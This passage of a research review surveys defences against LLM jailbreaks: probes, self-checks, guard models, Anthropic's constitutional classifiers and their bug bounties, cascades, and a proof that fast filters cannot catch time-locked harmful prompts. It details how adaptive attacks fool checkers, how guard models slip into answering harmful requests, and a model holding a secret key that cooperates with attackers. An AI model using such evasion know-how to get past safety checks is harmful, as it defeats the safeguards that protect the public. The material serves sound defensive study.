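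None of the 300 attack attempts succeeded against the stack of seven safeguards. Without the guard, 6.3% succeeded, about the same as the 5.3% that succeeded against the refusal-priming prompt alone. But the full stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts in the two collections. Without any safeguards, Llama-2 already refused half of the JailbreakBench prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts.

The middle-layer probe shows why a block rate is a poor measure of protection. It blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts produced for Llama-2, but nearly all of those would have failed against the undefended model anyway. The attacks that succeeded with the probe in place were almost the same ones that succeeded without it, with a φ of 0.965.

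The aggregator appeared to make Llama-2 much more vulnerable, because 50% of attacks aimed at the aggregator succeeded, compared with 15% for undefended Llama-2. To check this, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts from one run to Llama-2 with and without the aggregator. The prompts succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it, a difference that could be chance. The attack on the aggregator had mostly found better prompts, so the 15% rate understates what a more persistent attacker could do to undefended Llama-2.

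Both response models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment covered only single-message attacks. A more basic limit is that the method can measure correlated failures only if the safeguards fail fairly often. It is therefore least informative about safeguards that rarely fail, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

### What probes detect

On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the main attack had optimized against it. This contrast is partly built into the test, because the attacker could check candidates against the probe and submit only those that passed. But the probe also missed 670 of the 700 shared prompts that the attacker had aimed at other safeguards or at undefended Vicuna. The attack seems to have made the activations look harmless even when the attacker wasn't trying to fool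 the probe.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it then blocked 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

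One reason is that a probe may learn to detect something other than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often a probe scores a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from another, where 50% is chance. The early-layer probe scored harmful prompts above harmless ones only 64% of the time, but it scored prompts from one harmless collection above those from another 87% of the time, so it was mostly detecting topic or style. The middle-layer probe scored harmful prompts higher 93% of the time, but it also separated the two harmless collections 79% of the time.

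Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied this problem without an adaptive attacker. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were right over 98% of the time. On two other collections of harmful prompts, they recognized 0% to 43% of the prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the training data.

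To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in prompts but kept their form, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When they paraphrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original collections.

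When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections, including the two harmful ones on which the probes had failed. A self-check may therefore pick up information that a badly trained probe misses, as in Ding and colleagues' comparison of models as judges and writers. But nobody had tried to disguise these prompts.

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, found probes much more reliable. They trained probes at fifteen positions in each layer of a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for helpfulness without safety training. At most positions, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with around 80% accuracy, about as well as specialized guard models did on the same benchmark. Information about harmfulness was therefore spread widely through the network and didn't depend on safety training. The strongest signals came from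 certain *attention heads*, the small components that determine which earlier words the model draws on.

They then built a detector that averages the probes on just 16 heads. On eight collections they kept out of training, the version for Llama-2-13B averaged 94.0% accuracy, the same as GPT-5-mini. It correctly classified 99% of the 300 sensitive-sounding but harmless prompts in one of these collections. Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, had flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

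Training data probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each collection, and a probe trained on only two collections can succeed by learning how each is worded. The detector in *AISA* learned from several thousand prompts, including nine kinds of jailbreak and harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Song and colleagues give the training data half the credit for their results.

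However, information can be present throughout a network and still be easy for an attacker to disguise. Song and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place and sees only the model's final output. They also leave out some optimized attacks because these are resource-intensive and fragile. So their results are compatible with the middle-layer probe's complete failure against an attacker who could check every candidate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) treats unfamiliar datasets and adaptive attacks as separate problems, and suggests testing a probe against both.

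Yin, Han and Li (2026) report in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that signals of harm can persist in a model's middle layers even when a jailbreak succeeds. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the attack has erased all of these signals.

An instruction to the model can also make such signals easier to read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. They read the probe at the end of the instruction, then removed the instruction before the model answered. The probe is therefore a little like a self-check, except that the model never states a verdict. On datasets left out of training, the instruction improved the ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones by up to about 4 percentage points on average. On two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked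 as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement came from asking for any classification at all. For this reason, David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

None of these improvements shows that a probe can withstand an attacker who targets it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that better designs and more varied training data helped probes handle unfamiliar inputs but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their work informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed.

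## When the attacker also targets the checker

In most self-check experiments so far, the attacker tried to manipulate only the answer. An attacker who knows about the check would also try to make the checker approve the harmful text. If the text that misleads the response model also misleads the checker, this needs no extra work. Otherwise, the attacker has to fit two different manipulations into one prompt, and they may interfere with each other.

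### Attacks on a model that judges itself

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked a self-check directly. Their checker is a language model, run in a fresh context, that labels a text safe or unsafe. The system refuses whenever the label is "unsafe". The checker can be the response model or a different model, and it can read the request, the reply or both.

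They tested 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the system's answer contained no refusal words, the same crude measure that most of the intention analysis tests used. They assume an attacker who can only send prompts and observe the results, but their method of optimizing the attacks needs a model's weights. These are the attack success rates when one model both answers and checks:

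| Model | Checker reads | No checker | Only the response model attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Request | 95% | 0% | 18–59% |
| Vicuna-7B | Request and reply | 95% | 3% | 2–49% |
| Vicuna-7B | Reply | 95% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama-2 | Request | 45% | 0% | 4–27% |
| Llama-2 | Request and reply | 45% | 2% | 2–44% |
| Llama-2 | Reply | 45% | 1% | 21% |

The ranges cover several versions of the attack. A real attacker would use whichever works best, so the upper end matters most.

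When the attack targeted only the response model, the self-check was almost perfect. The text that got Vicuna to answer 95 of the 100 requests hardly ever misled Vicuna as a judge. Ding and colleagues had found the same gap between judging and writing, and here it persisted even when the attack was optimized on the model's own weights. Vicuna may partly have been reacting to strange-looking text, since it flagged 2% of harmless requests on their own but 91% when meaningless characters followed them. Llama-2 flagged only 11% of harmless requests with these characters and still caught every attacked request, so strange-looking text can't be the whole explanation.

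Attacks on both roles succeeded much more often, though in every test the system was still harder to attack than the undefended model. The gap was smallest for Llama-2, where 44% of attacks succeeded with the self-check and 45% without it. The 45% understates how vulnerable the undefended model was, because the text from the joint attack succeeded 66% of the time when the checker was removed. The check therefore stopped a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The result is also unstable, because two other attempts of the same kind succeeded only 35% and 20% of the time.

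Detection accounts for little of the protection. When the checker read only the request, the best attack on Vicuna succeeded 59% of the time. The same text succeeded 61% of the time without the checker, so the checker caught almost nothing. The rest of the drop from 95% occurred because text that also had to mislead the checker was worse at getting Vicuna to answer. For Llama-2, the best attack succeeded 27% of the time with or without the checker. This protection could disappear if someone found a better way to attack both roles at once, and Brown and colleagues say that their attacks are baselines, not the strongest possible.

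Three versions of the attack appear in the results for both the request-only check and the check of request and reply. Letting the checker also read the reply lowered attack success in five of the six comparisons, in one case from 57% to 21%. The 44% result for Llama-2 came from a version that the researchers don't seem to have tried on the request-only check.

An attack can sometimes reach the checker through the reply, even when the checker reads nothing else. On Vicuna, such an attack succeeded 67% of the time, and the checker caught none of the harmful replies. On Llama-2, the checker caught 2 of 23 harmful replies. When the checker could also read the request, it reduced the success of this kind of attack from 80% to 21% on Vicuna and from 48% to 6% on Llama-2. Reading the request apparently helped the checker recognize harm more than it exposed the checker to attack. Bayoumi and colleagues'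 reviewer also read only replies, and nobody attacked it this way.

### Other checkers for the same model

Brown and colleagues also had other checkers, including three commercial moderation services, read Vicuna's requests and replies. The last column gives the result of the most successful of three joint attacks.

| Checker for Vicuna | Only the response model attacked | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
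| Vicuna | 3% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 10% |
| Perspective | 37% | 47% |
| Azure | 63% | 57% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83% | 57% |

When the attack targeted only the response model, Vicuna was the best of these checkers, so sharing that model's weights did no visible harm. GPT-4 did far better under the joint attack, but it was probably never a target. Vicuna complied with the attack text at exactly the same rates whether GPT-4 or Vicuna was checking, which suggests that the researchers reused text they had optimized against Vicuna. An attack on one checker may therefore fail against another, but GPT-4 could still be vulnerable to an attack optimized against it.

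Using a checker from a different developer isn't enough by itself, either. The joint attack succeeded 57% of the time without any checker, and the Azure and OpenAI services did not lower that rate, even though the attack doesn't seem to have been aimed at them.

### A checker that runs in parallel

A self-check usually makes users wait. In *SelfDefend*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid most of the delay by starting two copies of a model when a request arrives. One writes the answer while the other checks the request, and the system holds the answer until the checker approves the request. The checker can give its approval in one word. In three of four configurations, more than 95% of ordinary requests took no extra time.

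The checker gets one of two prompts. Under the *direct* prompt, it must point out any part of the request that violates its safety policies. Under the *intent* prompt, it must summarize what the user wants and then judge the summary. This resembles intention analysis, but the check runs in its own context, and a fixed rule turns an unfavorable verdict into a refusal.

Wang and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as checkers of their own inputs, using ten collections of attacks. The table gives averages over the collections. For the last column, we multiply the two failure rates within each collection and average the products, so that differences in difficulty between collections don't count as correlation.

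| Model and prompt | Response model fails | Checker fails | Both fail | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 65.5% | 88.3% | 59.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | 65.5% | 32.3% | 23.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4, direct | 31.5% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4, intent | 31.5% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 6.2% |

On average, the two copies failed together only 1 to 3 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The wording of the check and the ability of the model mattered far more. With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 missed so many attacks that it was nearly useless as a checker, while GPT-4 did better with that prompt than with the other. The overlap was larger in one collection of 100 prompts, where 11 got past GPT-4's direct check and 10 of those also got past GPT-4 as the response model. About 4 would be expected by chance.

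The share of 805 everyday requests that the system answered fell by only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, though these requests weren't chosen to sound dangerous.

Some attackers in this test revised their prompts against the response model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but none targeted the checker. Wang and colleagues ran their adaptive tests only on separate checkers, which they had trained from Llama-2-7B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts under each prompt. Without the same tests on a model checking itself, we can't tell whether the separate weights helped.

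In the main adaptive test, the attacker could send prompts to the whole system and read its replies. The table averages results across three attack methods. "Before" means the attacker aimed only at the response model, and "after" means the attacker also had to get past the checker.

| Response model | No checker | Direct checker, before | Direct checker, after | Intent checker, before | Intent checker, after |
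|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 9% | 20% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 11% | 16% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44% | 14% | 14% | 12% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 11% | 20% | 10% | 13% |

Attacks succeeded more often when they were adapted to the checker, in one case twice as often, but the protected systems remained much safer than the undefended ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat comes from the same base model as the checkers, but its attack success rates after adaptation (14% and 15%) fell within the range for the other three models (13% to 20%). Meta's Llama Guard 3 was almost as good as the new checkers in this test, with averages between 18% and 22%.

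A harder test combined an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and a separate attack on its checker in one prompt. With the direct checker, the most successful of three attack methods got past both models 32% of the time, while Llama-2 alone would have answered 43% of those prompts. With the intent checker, only 1% to 4% of prompts got past both, depending on the method, although Llama-2 alone would have answered 47% to 83%.

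Wang and colleagues also attacked several checkers in isolation. When they had access to the weights, their attack succeeded every time against the original Llama Guard and 99% of the time against an earlier self-check that relies only on prompting, but only 8% to 9% of the time against the new checkers. Llama Guard is also built on Llama-2-7B, so the model family can't explain the difference. The researchers think their checkers are more robust because they identify the harmful part or purpose of a request before reaching a verdict.

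The test may exaggerate that advantage, because the attack had a harder goal against the intent checker than against Llama Guard. A different attack, designed to distract the new checkers from their task, succeeded 21% of the time against the direct checker and 17% against the intent checker, so the 8% to 9% is not an upper limit.

One result favors checking inputs with the response model's own weights. On harmful requests in Bengali, GPT-4 missed 14% with the direct prompt and 30% with the intent prompt, while the separately trained checkers missed 72% and 57%. Those checkers were trained only on English examples, whereas GPT-4 could read any request it could answer. A small guard model may be independent of the response model simply because it doesn't understand the request.

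### Guard models read the attacker's text too

A guard model is usually a retrained language model, and the attacker writes much of its input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) sent 1,445 harmful and harmless prompts to ten guard models. Two of them sometimes stopped classifying and answered the prompt as a chatbot would. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some answers contained material the guard should have blocked, such as disinformation articles. Young suspects that the guards retain behavior from their earlier training as general-purpose assistants, and that certain prompts trigger it.

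Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the safeguard itself produces harmful text. That is true if the guard's output reaches the user. If software only reads the guard's verdict, the danger depends on what the system does when there is no verdict. Blocking the request causes at most an unnecessary refusal, but letting it through means the guard hasn't checked it.

The two rates are rough because Young used a program to find long conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand. The format of the guards' instructions may also have contributed, since 13% to 21% of Nemotron's responses had no readable verdict when Young tried different formats. All the prompts were fixed, so nobody was deliberately trying to make a guard leave its role.

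Young also found that the most accurate guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 34% of 145 new ones. The new prompts hide harmful aims behind business or research language. The drop probably overstates the guard's weakness, because some of the new prompts seem reasonable to answer. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

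Guards' verdicts can also change when nobody is attacking them. Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's request. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such documents affect three versions of Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. They added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the guards' verdicts with and without the passages.

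The verdict on the request changed in 10.9% of cases on average, from about 3% for the steadiest guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong. A guard that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to change than wrong ones, so that proportion doesn't by itself show that documents make guards lenient. But the guards did miss about 7 percentage points more of the harmful requests.

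The guards were also unsteady when they judged replies. The researchers kept each reply the same and changed only whether the guard saw the documents along with the request. Verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases, and of a sample of 150 changes they labeled by hand, 64% were for the worse. Llama Guard 4 was the least steady of the three Llama Guards on requests but the steadiest on replies.

A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen documents also changed verdicts, though usually less often than relevant ones. Telling the guards about the documents, or letting them reason longer, helped only slightly.

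Retrieved documents can affect the response model as well. She and her colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval made unsafe answers more likely. So even without an attacker, a response model and a guard with different weights could fail together because they share a context. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

### One manipulation or two

In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) of the security vendor HiddenLayer used a single manipulation to get an input past both a response model and the language model that judges requests in OpenAI's Guardrails framework.

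Brown and colleagues needed two manipulations because the text that worked on Vicuna as a writer failed when Vicuna was the judge. Combining them usually weakened the attack on the writer, but on Llama-2 the combined text sometimes got more answers than the original attack.

The number of manipulations an attacker needs probably depends on the type of attack. If the attacker disguises the request, the response model still has to interpret it well enough to give a useful answer, and a copy of that model will probably interpret it correctly too. A disguised request is therefore harder to get past a self-check than past a weaker guard, which was the case with the requests in Bengali. If the attacker instead leaves the request readable and tries to make the checker ignore its instructions, the weaker guard may do better, because the copy is likely to be as easy to misdirect as the original. This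 is a conjecture, since neither Brown and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the same self-check.

Developers can test how many manipulations an attacker needs by sending the checker text optimized against the response model alone. If most of it passes, one manipulation is enough. Otherwise, developers can optimize text against the response model and the checker together, then rerun it with the checker switched off. If the attack succeeds much more often without the checker, the checker is catching attacks. If the two rates are close, like Vicuna's 59% and 61%, any remaining protection comes from the difficulty of combining two manipulations, which a better attack might overcome.

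## Separate classifiers around the response model

Some of the ready-made moderation services that Brown and colleagues tested gave almost no protection. Anthropic has instead trained narrow classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has offered hundreds of people money to get past them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The main goal was to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so one leaked answer does much less damage than a method that produces them all.

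### Training on a written constitution

Training starts from a *constitution*, a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also add attacks invented by another model and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Finally, they retrain a language model on all of this data to recognize harmful content.

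The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the response model answers. The output classifier reads only the reply, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate is too high, the system stops the reply. Because the output classifier never reads the request, it can't interpret a reply written in a code that the request set up. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code.

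Both classifiers in the main test were retrained versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the response model. Retraining changed their weights, but they still came from the model they guarded, so they were closer to a self-check than the word "separate" suggests.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack this system, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the system, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

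None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but no report answered more than five at the full-detail standard. The prototype was also unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, though this may refer to a different round of testing.

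One report seemed at first to show a complete success, but the result came from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Independent classifiers do not protect against such a fault, because it is in the software that acts on their outputs.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against systems with fewer safeguards.

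| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because participants reworded many questions so heavily that the answers no longer counted. Safety training hardly helped against these prompts, but the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. We can't calculate φ for the two classifiers because there is no result for the output classifier alone.

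Partial success may be worth little to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with 50 steps that must all succeed. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of success at each step, and a half-detailed one gives 50%. Based on the best participant's results, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. This lowers the average chance per step from 95% to 77%, and the chance of finishing from about 8% to about two in a million. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation treats the steps as independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works at every step, would again have about an 8% chance of finishing, so the estimate holds only as long as nobody finds one.

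### Training against prompting

A second version was practical enough to deploy. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. On a fixed test that included kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

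Sharma and colleagues compared these classifiers with three that relied only on prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a plain instruction, step-by-step reasoning or 32 worked examples. The prompted classifiers were close to a self-check in a fresh context, since the checker was the response model or a slightly older version of it. The trained Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused less real traffic and cost less.

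The comparison somewhat favored the trained classifiers. They had learned from many jailbreaks on the same subject, and the researchers had used their jailbreak collection to set the score at which the classifiers block. The researchers also didn't revise the attacks against any of the systems. Still, a smaller model with the right training can evidently check better than the response model with only a prompt.

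The advantage came from training, and probably not from having different weights. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false refusal rate. A copy of the response model trained on that data would probably have done better than Haiku, but it would have cost more to run.

### Reading the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in checking prompts and replies separately. Some attacks spread the harmful request through the prompt so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its reply, which the output classifier sometimes couldn't interpret without the request. The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt first and then checks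 the reply against it as the model writes.

Brown and colleagues found that a checker usually does better when it reads the request as well as the reply. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this finding.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in successive bug bounties, this time using eight questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it elicited answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows compute relative to the first system.

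| System | High-risk attacks | Attack queries | Compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the exchange classifier is much more robust. They base it on the classifier's rate of high-risk attacks per query, which was less than half that of the older design. At the older system's rate, we would expect about four high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence because chance would produce a gap that large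 in their favor only about 4% of the time. This calculation still assumes that queries are independent, but one participant may send thousands while working on a single idea. The bounties also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models.

Against the older design, participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work each. They found one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours of work, and none against the last two systems. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. So the bounty results don't show the limit of what a skilled attacker can do.

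Most of the large improvement in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final system, didn't come from the new design. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The large gain was in compute, which fell by more than 95%.

### A probe beside an external classifier

The last two systems in the table are *cascades*. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to refuse. In the final system, the first classifier is a probe on the response model's activations, and the second is a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5.

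For each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the response model and computes a weighted sum, a. It averages this over the last 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal:

z_t = (a_t + a_{t−1} + … + a_{t−15}) / 16

A higher z_t means the exchange looks more harmful. In training, each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^{z_t}. Tokens that look harmless then get little weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score and still flag what comes later. Confident false alarms get a lot of weight, so the probe learns to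 avoid them.

The probe adds almost no computation, since the response model has to compute the activations anyway. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

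final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers tested whether the two catch different attacks, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, Haiku and one about a third of its size. Each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as Haiku. Together, the probe and Haiku let through substantially fewer than either did alone, whereas adding the smaller classifier to Haiku helped only modestly. Haiku's scores were also less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's.

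This is good evidence that a check using the response model's weights can add to one that doesn't. In this case, it added more than a second external classifier did. The joint miss rate depends on how much the checkers share with each other, so a checker doesn't necessarily become more useful by sharing less with the response model.

The reported correlation is between the checkers' rankings of all the attacks, so it isn't φ. Two checkers could rank easily caught attacks differently and still miss the same few. The combination's lower attack success is more direct evidence, although the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to test it. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku, so choosing them this way probably made little difference.

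It is also unclear whether the weights were responsible. The two external classifiers were retrained language models that worked from the text, while the probe was a different kind of checker built on a different model. A probe on another model of similar size, applied to the same exchange, might have complemented Haiku just as well. All three checkers came from Anthropic and were trained on much the same examples, so the experiment doesn't test a checker from another model family.

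Finally, the set of attacks was fixed. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic now says instead that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe failed, which is a reason to doubt that claim, but their attacker could test candidate attacks directly against the probe, and Anthropic's participants could not.

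In the bug bounty on the final system, people who adapted to the probe found one high-risk attack in about 1,736 hours. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, we would expect between one and two. This suggests that using a probe let the system run on an eighth of the compute without noticeably weakening it, but it isn't evidence that the probe made the system stronger.

### How a cascade differs from a stack

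An attacker can beat a cascade, but not a stack, by getting past the first checker alone, because the second reads only the exchanges that the first escalates. An attack that is escalated can still succeed by misleading the second checker. Suppose the first checker fails to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges, and the second would miss 3% of all harmful exchanges. If their misses never coincide, the cascade misses 5%. If the second would also miss everything the first misses, the cascade misses only 3%. Overlap between the checkers' misses therefore lowers a simple cascade's miss rate, although it raises a stack's.

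A cascade also refuses a harmless request only if both checkers flag it, whereas adding a checker to a stack can only add false refusals. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. They think the two classifiers made unrelated errors, so the first cleared many harmless requests that the second would have flagged. They caution that this might not last against an attacker who looks for ways to avoid triggering the first stage.

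Anthropic defends against that attacker by setting a low threshold for the probe. The probe sends about 5.5% of real traffic to the external classifier, although the whole system refuses only 0.05%. To avoid that second check, an attacker must make an exchange look less suspicious to the probe than roughly the most suspicious 5.5% of real traffic. When both classifiers score an exchange, the system averages their scores, so each can offset the other's errors if they catch different attacks.

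### Classifiers from another model family

Outsiders can't examine the parts of Anthropic's system separately, so in *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, built an open one. Their response model was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. In their best pipeline, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 acted as both input and output classifier, guided only by a prompt with worked examples. The system returned nothing if either classifier's score passed its threshold.

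Unlike Anthropic, McKenzie and colleagues did not show the request to the output classifier, because they didn't want a prompt that had misled the first classifier to reach the second too. They expect that real systems may still need a checker that reads both the request and the response to handle ambiguous cases.

The researchers tried three kinds of fixed attack on ClearHarm, a collection of extremely harmful requests with no legitimate use. Each attack made several attempts per request, up to 40 in one case. None succeeded against the Gemma pipeline. But the researchers had set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, which they say is too many for most uses and favors the defender.

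The different model family doesn't explain the result. Classifiers based on a smaller Qwen3 model, from the same family as the response model, also let through none of the ClearHarm requests under the attack that worked best overall. The wording of the prompt and its examples seem to have mattered more. Gemma 2 with this prompt also did better than ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google trained from the same base model. This reverses Anthropic's finding that training beats prompting, probably because Anthropic trained its classifiers on the kind of request in the test, whereas ShieldGemma is a general-purpose guard.

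Attacks on the Gemma pipeline succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests when the researchers developed them on that pipeline, and on 33% when they developed them on a substitute pipeline with Qwen3 classifiers.

McKenzie and colleagues draw several lessons for defenders:

- Don't reveal which component blocked a request. Refusals from a classifier should look like the model's own refusals.
- Run every stage even after one has flagged the request, so that the response time gives nothing away.
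- Don't release the safeguards, or close relatives of them, as open models or public moderation services.
- Build safeguards that differ from anything an attacker could use as a substitute, for example by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model.

Bayoumi and colleagues found that hiding replies from the attacker made little difference. But their attacker revised whole prompts and wasn't trying to defeat the components one at a time, so their result is only weak evidence against the first lesson.

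The last two lessons concern a different kind of independence, between the checker and whatever the attacker can practice on. A guard model that anyone can download has little of this independence, even if it comes from another developer. A proprietary model that checks its own inputs has more, because outsiders don't have the weights, but they can still imitate the check by asking the public version of the model whether a request is harmful.

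### The gap in capability between checker and model

Most developers use checkers smaller than the response model to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some response models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can block harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones, however the filter is trained.

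The theorem applies to any source of harmless prompts that are varied enough. For each such source, there is a second source, about equally fast, and a language model that responds harmfully to the second source's prompts. No filter much faster than that model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are locked messages that the sender can create quickly but that take the recipient a set amount of computation to open, even with many processors in parallel.

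The best-known puzzle uses a number n = pq, where p and q are large secret primes. The key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n

for a known number r. As far as anyone knows, someone without p and q has to square r again and again, t times in a row. The sender knows p and q and can take a shortcut, by first computing e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n, which gives the same key in far fewer steps.

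In the proof, the sender locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides it in the random choices of wording in an otherwise ordinary prompt. The response model has enough time to recover those choices, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter with much less time can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem favors a self-check, or a guard as strong as the response model, because a checker with as much computing time as the model can solve the puzzle too. In two further theorems, the model holds a secret key, and no efficient filter without the key can recognize the harmful prompts, however capable it is. A checker with the model's own weights would have the key. But such a model is cooperating with the attacker, so its own check would be worthless, and someone else would have to inspect its internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires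 access to the architecture and weights, though they don't prove that such access is enough.

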